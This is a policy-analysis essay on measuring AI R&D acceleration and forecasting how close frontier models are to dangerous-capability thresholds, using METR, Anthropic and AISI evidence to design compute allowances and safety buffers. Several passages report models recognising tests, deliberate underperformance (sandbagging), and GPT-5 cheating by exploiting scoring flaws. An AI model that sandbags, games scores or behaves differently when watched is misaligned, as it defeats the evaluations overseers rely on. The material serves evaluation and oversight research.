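With the 10x estimate, the reported 9% would be enough. If we also correct for labour, the feedback falls short again, at 3% against the 7% needed. Research effort may also have grown much faster than 3x recently. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If algorithmic progress did not speed up to match, the return to research is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher.

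Two of the nine authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration a "very loose" first draft in a METR note (2026). They think the most uncertain link is the extent to which more capable models speed up algorithmic progress, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. So the calculation is good evidence that a regulator should watch the second number, but it only weakly indicates which side of the threshold the laboratories are on.

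### What could make a speed-up fade

The product can also fall after it has passed 1. Suppose training a model has two necessary parts that each use 50 units of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If it makes that part 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, and further work on the same part can save at most another 0.5 units. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test.

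*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The comparison builds on the common view among researchers that agents have so far found only the low-hanging fruit. If so, an early burst of gains is weak evidence of how many remain.

Growth in compute may limit how fast algorithms improve, which matters a great deal for a cap on that growth. Research that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5x a year at the largest scale but only 1.5x a year at small scale, so many improvements help only in larger runs. In the extreme case they describe, better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available compute. Capping compute growth at 1.6x a year would then hold growth in effective compute to about 2.5x a year, however fast AI invented new algorithms, and the 27x example would be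 far too pessimistic.

However, researchers may have favoured methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If run size were capped, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit runs within the cap.

The speed-up might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think work that computers can check automatically, such as software and mathematics, is more likely to accelerate than work in less orderly fields. If so, the speed-up would probably steepen the cyber risk curve more than the biology curve, because a test can show immediately whether an exploit works, while people still have to grow the cells in biology.

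### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured in their own research

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It put that share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so errors in their ratings affect the result.

The 26% is a share of work, so it doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If it were a share of working time, and Claude's part took no time while people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also assists with the rest, so the speed-up could be higher. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement), thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation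 by the end of that year. A rise over six months is little evidence for such a forecast. A straight line through Anthropic's first and last figures reaches 50% in early 2027, whereas an S-shaped curve through the same figures reaches it in October 2026.

Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up was lower than the rise in the index might suggest. In August it reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but it believed the speed-up was less than twofold. It was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, according to Benzinga (2026). Outside the company, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the research abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure.

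OpenAI said in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Willison (2026) describes a chart from OpenAI's account in which the company's daily spending on AI for the median researcher rose from almost nothing in February to around $600 in late August, with most of the increase after July. Willison guesses that staff had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

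That chart shows how much researchers use AI. The author Ramez Naam finds less change in what the models achieve, and he reads their results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. Both findings can be true if a research task counts as complete only when every part works. Models can then become much more useful as assistants while their success rate on whole tasks hardly moves, as happened with partial progress in the simulated cyberattacks. Heavy use is therefore poor evidence that research is going faster.

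Reports from staff have a similar weakness. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone would have more than doubled each researcher's effective output if the new code were as good and as concise, line for line, as code from before 2025. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, research as a whole could be going less than twice as fast. If labour again counts for a third, doubling every researcher's output raises research effort by only 26%, and doubling research effort would take an eightfold increase in output.

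### METR's redacted report on Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 people, and examined data on training compute, staffing and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

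METR based its main public figure on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

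The estimate also relies on models that the public cannot use. thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7 and that METR attributes its higher figure to including newer, unreleased models.

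METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it, though other causes probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. Some of the support for this estimate comes from informal staff polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence. Staff reported that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this is double what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before.

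Readers cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. He promised a report with the company's own analysis.

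A doubling would have practical consequences, because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about that level. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached it, but Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks they now have.

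METR's central estimates are that Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. By those estimates, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI speeds it up by a factor of about 1.7. That is less than two, but the difference is well within METR's margin of error. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

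The doubling may be more serious for someone setting a compute cap than it looks, because METR measured how fast the models improved, which depends on both compute and algorithms. In the example where compute and algorithms each grow 3x a year, effective compute grows by 0.95 OOMs a year. If that doubles to 1.9 OOMs while compute still grows 3x, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before (the last row of the first table). A regulator would then have to shrink training runs by two-thirds every year to restore the old pace. If the true acceleration is 1.4x rather than 2x, algorithms need to improve only 1.8 times as fast.

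These figures depend on how much of Anthropic's progress came from compute, which the company has not published. They also assume that the index measures real ability. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration may apply only to tasks a computer can grade, not to messier work that is harder to define.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in its current view.

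### Could pretraining research jump as mathematics did?

In his OpenAI post on prediction error, Jakub Pachocki argues that a step change could come from AI doing just one part of the work, research on pretraining algorithms. He thinks the debate about replacing human researchers misses this. Because the mathematics results arrived so suddenly, he thinks a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

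His reason is that researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. If large improvements are still undiscovered, a model that is good at having ideas could find many of them quickly. Boaz Barak, also at OpenAI, describes the resulting loop in a thread that thezvi quotes: clever ideas lower a model's prediction error, and better models are better at coming up with clever ideas. Pachocki does not expect research on aligning and monitoring models to keep up.

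Some evidence suggests that large improvements can still be found cheaply. If Magic did match a leading open model with about one-fiftieth of the compute, as it claims, then a small company found a very large improvement without an AI laboratory's budget. Models may also be getting better at choosing what to try. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

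The analogy with mathematics is weakest in how ideas are tested. Checking a finished proof takes very little computing power, but to test an idea about pretraining, researchers have to train models with and without it, often at several sizes, because an improvement in a small model can vanish in a large one. Pachocki concedes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does.

Suppose a laboratory has enough compute to test 100 ideas a week, and two of them work. A model that produces ten times as many ideas of the same quality adds nothing, because the laboratory can still test only 100. If the model also picks better ideas, so that five in 100 work, the laboratory makes 2.5 times as many useful discoveries. For a tenfold increase, 20 in 100 would have to work. Mathematics has no comparable limit, so a model that produces ten times as many proofs of the same quality produces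 ten times as many results.

The limit is looser if most of the gains come from experiments that need little compute. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people had achieved a 33-fold speed-up over 82 improvements. The Decoder reports that six AI models worked on the problem alone, with budgets of up to $10,000 in compute, and that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. The models started from a heavily optimised version, so there may have been little left to find, and the test predates the strongest models. Still, the agents did not produce a rapid run of improvements, even though each experiment needed little compute.

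The mathematics jump is also a single case, and thezvi doubts that lower prediction error caused it. A sudden rise in good ideas in 2027 seems possible, but an equally sudden rise in tested improvements is less likely unless models become very good at predicting which experiments will succeed.

If experiments limit the pace of AI research, the compute that laboratories spend on them matters more than the size of their largest run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and 90% to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A cap on the size of a single run would not restrict that 90%, and a company barred from training a larger model could use its spare chips for more experiments.

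## Judging in advance how near the next model is to a threshold

A regulator who wants to tighten an allowance near a threshold first has to estimate threshold proximity, which is how much further progress separates today's models from the threshold. The most useful unit is OOMs of effective compute, because the regulator can then compare the distance with the size of the next training run. The estimate takes six steps:

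1. Define the threshold as a set of tasks.
2. Test today's best model and a series of smaller ones on those tasks.
3. Correct for the elicitation gap, the difference between what a test draws out of a model and what the model can do when better prompted, tooled or further trained.
4. Extrapolate to the planned run.
5. Add a safety buffer, a margin below the threshold at which precautions already begin.
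6. Test again during training, and stop if the results run ahead of the forecast.

Developers and government testers have tried each of these steps, and the extrapolation has gone wrong most visibly.

### Defining the threshold as tasks

Company policies mostly state thresholds in words, which people interpret differently. Early in 2026, Anthropic's threshold for AI research referred to compressing two years of past AI progress into one. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April it chose the pace. In July, Anthropic specified in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the threshold would not be crossed if AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise be but other causes kept the overall pace flat. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Nobody could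 fairly have scored a forecast made in February, because the threshold's definition changed twice in five months.

Tasks leave less room for this, since a model either gets through AISI's Zero Energy network or it doesn't. For dangers that are harder to simulate, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes an approach that starts from outcomes. The developer lists outcomes it would find intolerable, writes scenarios in which someone uses a model to bring them about, and tests whether the model uniquely enables any of the scenarios, using their steps as tasks. This approach can miss scenarios that nobody thought of, which is why Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 required a compelling case that the company had not overlooked any threat that carried substantial risk.

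The definition also needs a success rate. In the invented example from earlier, the chance of success reaches 50% at 2 OOMs above today and 10% about 0.55 OOM sooner. Under a cap of 0.2 OOM a year, if two regulators chose the same task but one used a 10% success rate and the other 50%, they would disagree by almost three years about when models will reach the threshold.

### What tests of today's models miss

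Testing one model shows how capable it is, but testers need a series of models, trained with the same recipe at different sizes, to see how quickly capability rises with compute. If the tests don't bring out the models' full ability, they underestimate both the capability and how quickly it rises.

In September 2023, the first version of Anthropic's policy tried to account for this by counting a model as dangerous if extra training worth less than 1% of its total training cost could bring out the dangerous ability. A year later, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the model makes many attempts and the tester keeps the best one. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, so leaving out best-of-N can make a model look much less capable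 than it is. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

Gains that a tester misses make a threshold look further away than it is. Heim and Koessler estimate that improvements made after training can be worth 5 to 20 times the training compute, or 0.7 to 1.3 orders of magnitude (OOM). If a tester missed gains worth 1 OOM, a threshold that seemed 1.5 OOM away would be 0.5 OOM away, within reach of one ordinary step up in size. A constant correction wouldn't fix this, because newer models gain more from generous testing. AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets.

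Models can also tell when someone is testing them. Needham and colleagues measured this in 2025 by asking models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have ranked the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Later models may well do better. If a model is more cautious when it recognises a test, its score may understate what it would do for an attacker. Anthropic warns in its current policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

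Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is the extreme case of a score that understates a model's ability. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) judged it unlikely in GPT-5 after using AI to review the model's written reasoning. The same review found many instances of GPT-5 cheating, which usually makes a score too high, because a model that exploits a flaw in the scoring gets credit for a task it did not do. Testers therefore can't correct every score by adding a fixed amount and have to read what the model did.

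### Easier tasks that rule a danger out

If a model can't do an easy part of a dangerous job, it can't do the whole job. Testers can use an easier proxy task to rule out a danger with less work. For AI research, Anthropic's 2025 policy used software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model could not do a wide range of them on its own, the company considered that enough to conclude it was below both AI research thresholds.

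The inference works in only one direction, because a model that passes the proxy may be just short of the threshold or far from it. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

The same thing happened in biology. According to Anthropic (2026), its models now pass most of the tests that it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes don't show that the risk is high either. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial to resolve the question, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. A proxy can therefore work very well for years and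 then stop being informative when a regulator needs it most.

Arranging several proxies in order of difficulty makes them more useful. *Responsible Scaling*, from the policy research institute IAPS, similarly proposes setting a lower risk threshold at one hundredth of the higher one. The steeper the curve, the less warning this gives. On the early part of the logistic curve, a hundredfold rise in risk takes 4.6 times the width of the climb.

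| Width of the climb | Compute between the lower and higher thresholds |
|---|---|
| 0.1 OOM | 0.46 OOM (about 3x) |
| 0.25 OOM | 1.15 OOM (about 14x) |
| 0.8 OOM | 3.7 OOM (about 5,000x) |

If the curve for a hard cyberattack is as steep as the one in the first row, one ordinary step up in compute could take a model from the lower threshold past the higher one.

### Extending the trend to the planned run

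To forecast the planned run, testers fit a curve to the smaller models' results and extend it. Success rates are awkward to extend because they can't go above 100%, so analysts usually convert them to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the success rate follows a logistic curve against the logarithm of compute, the log-odds rise in a straight line.

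In an invented example, three models, each with 3.2 times the compute of the one before, succeed at the hardest step of an attack 2, 5 and 12 times in 100 attempts. Their log-odds are about −3.9, −2.9 and −2.0, so each half-OOM adds roughly 0.95. A planned run 1 OOM above the largest model would reach −0.1, a success rate of 48%.

However, the samples are consistent with very different forecasts. If the true rates of the smallest and largest models were 4% and 10%, the forecast would be 23%. If they were 1% and 15%, it would be about 75%. Both forecasts assume that the line stays straight and the recipe doesn't change. More attempts on the small models would narrow the range with little compute, but the forecast could still be wrong if the recipe changed.

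Testers who lack a series of models with known compute extrapolate a trend over time instead. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that ordinary benchmarks are poor for this because nobody has yet built ones hard enough to challenge the AIs of 2027, so nobody can forecast scores on them. Time horizons avoid this problem by placing every task on one scale, the time it takes a person.

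### How the time-horizon forecasts turned out

In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' time horizon on cyber tasks, meaning the length of task they could complete, was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, and AISI said it was unclear whether this was an isolated break or a new, faster trend.

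AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Getting from there to eight-hour tasks takes 4.9 doublings, which is 39 months at the November rate and 23 months at the February rate. In May 2026, less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed all of AISI's six tasks estimated at eight hours or more, every time. If compute grew at the recent pace of 0.7 OOM a year, the February trend put the eight-hour level 1.3 OOM away when it was about 0.4 OOM away, a miss of 0.9 OOM. The conversion from months to compute is crude, as OpenAI's loss figures showed, and better methods probably account for much of the difference, but a regulator relying on the trend would still have had a wrong forecast.

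AISI had checked how much its 4.7-month figure depended on any single model. When it left out one model at a time, the figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check tests whether the past data agree, so it can't rule out that the next model will differ from the earlier ones.

Saturation makes the problem worse, because when a model solves every task, testers learn only the minimum it can do. Six successes in six independent attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 61%, and equally consistent with an ability to do tasks ten times longer. AISI's longest task is 12 hours, and AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks, using expert estimates for the rest. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable, and says that without the limit success rates are too high to calculate time horizons.

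METR has run into the same limit on software tasks. In January, its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) still called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated", and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a regulator set a threshold at 40-hour tasks, a measurement of "at least 16 hours" would mean that the threshold is at most 1.3 doublings away, or about five months at a four-month doubling time, and that models may already have passed it.

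Even below the limit, individual horizon estimates vary more than the trend does. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explained a statistical mistake whose recent correction had cut newer models' horizons by up to 20%, and noted that results become more sensitive to the choice of analysis as the suite saturates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), accounted for uncertainty in METR's human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months of progress. So the data show how fast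 models are approaching a threshold more reliably than how far away they are, and an allowance that depends on distance uses the less reliable number.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated horizons for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that each equal multiple of human time is an equal step in difficulty for an AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A trend fitted to models improving within the easier range would, on its own, overestimate the speed of later progress.

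The choice of trend also matters more the further ahead one looks. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, fits a doubling time of 3.5 months to newer data, down from the original seven, and compares this with a path on which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026. Starting from 16-hour tasks, a year of 3.5-month doublings leads to tasks of about 170 hours, roughly a month of work, while a year of seven-month doublings leads to about 52 hours.

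### Test tasks and real work

The cyber forecasts were too low, but Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts of real research work have been far too high. He partly blames the way testers choose tasks. Testers need tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, so they favour clear-cut problems and leave out most of the messiness of real work.

METR's own results from November 2026 give him some support. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and tasks that require judgment to METR's usual ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially in some abilities, but that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

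Forecasts can be too late for some tasks and too early for others. They have been too late for cyberattacks, where computers can check success. AI research is a mixed case, because engineering is easy to check but choosing a research direction is not. In biology, forecasts that rely on written tests are likely to be too early, as the laboratory trial with beginners suggested.

### Asking forecasters, and forecasting rare events

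Where there is no trend to extend, a regulator can ask people for forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys panels of experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Its panels have tended to expect AI advances later than they happened. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

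Specialists closer to the work have also underestimated the speed-up. thezvi notes that METR's team did not expect to find AI substantially speeding up research at Anthropic, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR's central estimate was about twofold. This may be partly because outsiders can't see the newest models. The Indian Express reports that the models behind the acceleration were internal and that three of them finished training between July and October, so anyone forecasting from released models was using information several months old.

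A regulator can correct for a panel's consistent bias. If events have typically arrived in half the time the panel predicted, the regulator can halve the panel's next estimate, though a handful of past questions is weak evidence for any correction factor. Panels are more valuable for questions that tests can't answer, such as whether a trained biologist could get past a particular obstacle with better advice, and the spread of their answers gives a first idea of how large the buffer must be. Anthropic's 2025 policy required each full assessment to include a small version of this, an informal forecast of whether further training and better prompting would improve the results before the next round.

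Another method forecasts behaviour too rare to appear in testing. If a model gives no dangerous answer in 1,000 test queries, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 30,000 dangerous answers in 10 million uses. Testers can instead estimate each query's chance of producing the behaviour, even if it never does so in testing, and track how the highest chance grows as they add queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If the pattern holds, the worst of 10 million queries would have a one-in-ten chance. Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that forecasts of this type held up over as much as a thousandfold increase in queries.

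This method forecasts how one model will behave in much heavier use, which is relevant to the number of attempts in the risk formula. It can't show what a larger model will do unless testers repeat it across a series of models. It also fails if real attackers write queries unlike the ones in the sample.

### How early precautions have to start

The safety buffer has to cover both the error in the forecast and the size of the next step. Take a regulator whose best estimate puts a threshold at 10²⁸ FLOP and whose forecasts miss by up to 0.5 OOM. The threshold could be as low as 3.2 × 10²⁷. If the next run will be 0.5 OOM larger than the current one, a developer now at 10²⁷ would land exactly on it. Precautions therefore have to start at 10²⁷, which is 1 OOM before the estimated threshold:

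buffer = largest forecast miss + size of the next step

Two other terms can belong in the sum. One is post-training improvements that developers discover after the forecast, since they can apply these to an existing model. The other is algorithmic progress before the next decision, if the cap counts only physical compute. With a cap of 0.2 OOM a year and algorithms adding about 0.4 OOM, the total yearly step is about 0.6 OOM.

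| Forecast miss | Next step | Later post-training gain | Buffer | Precautions start at this share of the estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 OOM | 0.2 OOM | none | 0.7 OOM | 1/5 |
| 0.5 OOM | 0.5 OOM | none | 1.0 OOM | 1/10 |
| 0.9 OOM (as in AISI's trend) | 0.5 OOM | none | 1.4 OOM | 1/25 |
| 0.5 OOM | 0.5 OOM | 0.7 OOM (5x) | 1.7 OOM | 1/50 |
| 0.9 OOM | 0.5 OOM | 1.3 OOM (20x) | 2.7 OOM | 1/500 |

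The last row is close to useless as a rule, because for a threshold estimated at 10²⁸ FLOP it would start precautions at about the size of GPT-4. Adding up worst cases overstates the total error if the errors are independent, since independent errors are rarely all large at once. A miss of 0.5 OOM and an independent surprise of 0.7 OOM would typically combine to about 0.9 OOM rather than 1.2. But these errors probably aren't independent. A breakthrough in training methods would both make the trend forecast too late and produce post-training gains, so simple addition is closer to right than it would be for independent errors.

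The calculation also assumes the forecast misses by at most 0.5 OOM. If 0.5 OOM is instead one standard deviation of the forecast error, there is about a 16% chance that the threshold is nearer than the buffer allows for. Reducing that chance to 5% would require allowing 0.8 OOM for forecast error, which would bring the total buffer to 1.3 OOM.

At a growth rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, cutting the largest forecasting error from 0.5 to 0.3 OOM would let developers work for one more year without extra precautions.

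### The fourfold rule and what replaced it

Anthropic's 2023 policy set out this scheme in detail. The company would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for tests that would trigger at a sixth of the effective compute needed to make a model dangerous.

The sixfold buffer had to be larger than the fourfold interval between tests. In the worst case, a model is tested just before it reaches a sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute, and the test triggers no warning. By the next test, its effective compute has quadrupled to two-thirds of the dangerous level, so the warning comes with a factor of 1.5 to spare. If a 90-day run at constant speed would reach the dangerous level on its last day, these tests fall on days 15 and 60, which leaves 30 days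 to finish testing and act. With a threefold buffer, the second test could come after the model had passed the dangerous level.

If a model triggered a test before the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic would pause training. If a model turned out to have already crossed the threshold, the company would immediately lock down access to it and consider deleting it.

The fourfold interval was 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) and the buffer was 0.78, which left only 0.18 OOM for error. A regulator who kept that interval but expected forecasts to miss by up to 0.5 OOM would need a buffer of about 13x.

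In its 2024 review, Anthropic said that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish even the smaller, sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not confidently predict one. It thought this posed little risk as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

The October 2024 version dropped the sixfold buffer because Anthropic judged the science of evaluation too immature to specify the size of the margin. It required instead an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the calendar limit from three months to six, arguing that the shorter limit had led its teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical forum post, objected that the company now promised only to check "routinely"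 whether a full assessment was due, which is weaker than promising one at least every six months. Under a footnote in Anthropic's 2025 version, if a model came out just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place.

Under the policy in place since February 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal one could pose significantly greater risks. A fixed schedule is simpler to follow, but it allows more progress between reports as progress speeds up. The company's own example of normal progress is a ninefold rise in effective compute per year, which is threefold in six months. If the pace doubled, as METR thinks it roughly has at Anthropic, effective compute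 would rise 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months. The fourfold rule would have required a test well before the six months were up.

### Testing inside the run

Testing checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, replaces part of the forecast with measurement and gives the last chance to act before the model is finished. A rule that requires tests only after a fourfold increase in compute would miss many of the increases that matter here. A run half an order of magnitude larger than the last tested model is only a 3.2-fold increase, so it would finish without triggering a test.

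Tests spaced evenly in OOMs fit better, and they leave more time than one might expect. A 100-day run at constant speed that ends at 3.2 times the previous model's compute passes that model's total on day 32. It is halfway from there to its final size, in OOMs, on day 56, with 44 days of training left. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish a full assessment within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. A developer that began such an assessment at the halfway point could therefore finish it in time to stop the run early.

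Tests of a half-trained model are harder to interpret than tests of a finished one. In 2023, Anthropic warned that a half-trained model may perform worse than its compute would suggest, partly because it hasn't yet had slow and expensive fine-tuning. Its solution was to do some fine-tuning on the checkpoint before testing it. But reinforcement learning mostly comes after pretraining, so a lightly fine-tuned checkpoint could look safe when the finished model would not be. A developer can reduce this error by applying its newest post-training method to an older model and measuring the improvement. If the method is worth 0.7 OOM on the older model, the tester can add roughly that much to each checkpoint. The correction may not stay accurate, since Mythos Preview's scores rose between one checkpoint and a later one without any new release.

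The developer also needs to write down, before the run starts, a rule for when to stop it. In the invented case above, the forecast for the hardest step was 48% at the end of a run 1 OOM larger, and the same line predicts 26% at the halfway point, measured in OOMs. If the checkpoint there scores 45%, the model is about 0.4 OOM ahead of the forecast, and the finished model would score about 68%. Without a rule, the people deciding whether to stop would have used a third of the run's compute by then and would have a strong motive to blame the test.

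### Who gains from a low score

Developers usually compete for high scores, but an allowance that shrinks as models approach a threshold would reward low scores on dangerous tasks. A developer could get low scores without lying, by allowing one attempt per task where an attacker would make ten, setting a small token budget, or skipping the fine-tuning. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task and 100 million on its ranges. Both budgets are reasonable, but they lead to very different estimates of what the same model can do.

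Anthropic's current policy leaves much to the developer's own judgment. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision on each Risk Report. The policy requires a full outside review only if the company itself concludes that a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Ajeya Cotra of METR already disagrees with the company about whether it has crossed that threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, can also request such a review, and at least 200 employees see the report without redactions.

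Outside testers can reduce the risk of misleadingly low scores. For GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, though the checklist depends on honest answers. A regulator could go further by having outside testers set the token budget, the number of attempts and the fine-tuning before they see any results, and by using the higher score when the testers' and the developer's scores differ.

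## Choosing between a constant allowance and one that tightens

Suppose a regulator's best estimate puts a dangerous-capability threshold at 100 times the size of today's largest training run, which is 2 OOMs away. A constant allowance would spread those 2 OOMs evenly over the years. A tightening allowance would let training runs grow quickly at first and more slowly as they approach the threshold.

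### Two schedules that arrive in the same year

Let x again be the number of OOMs above today's largest run, so that the estimated threshold is at x = 2. Under one possible tightening rule, developers may increase training compute by 0.5 OOM a year until they reach x = 1, and by 0.2 OOM a year after that. They reach x = 1 in year 2 and the threshold in year 7. A constant allowance of 0.286 OOM a year also brings them to the threshold in year 7, but they reach x = 1 halfway through that period, so they spend 3.5 years in the last OOM before the threshold instead of five.

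The next table adds two other constant rates. Its last column uses the invented curve from earlier, which puts the chance of success at a dangerous task at 0.03% today and 50% at x = 2.

| Growth allowance (OOM a year) | Reaches x = 1 | Reaches x = 2 | Time in the last OOM | Largest yearly rise in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | year 2 | year 4 | 2 years | 38 points |
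| 0.5 up to x = 1, then 0.2 | year 2 | year 7 | 5 years | 19 points |
| 0.286 throughout | year 3.5 | year 7 | 3.5 years | 26 points |
| 0.2 throughout | year 5 | year 10 | 5 years | 19 points |

A smaller yearly rise in allowed training compute is better because testers who check models once a year are then more likely to notice a climb in risk before it is over.

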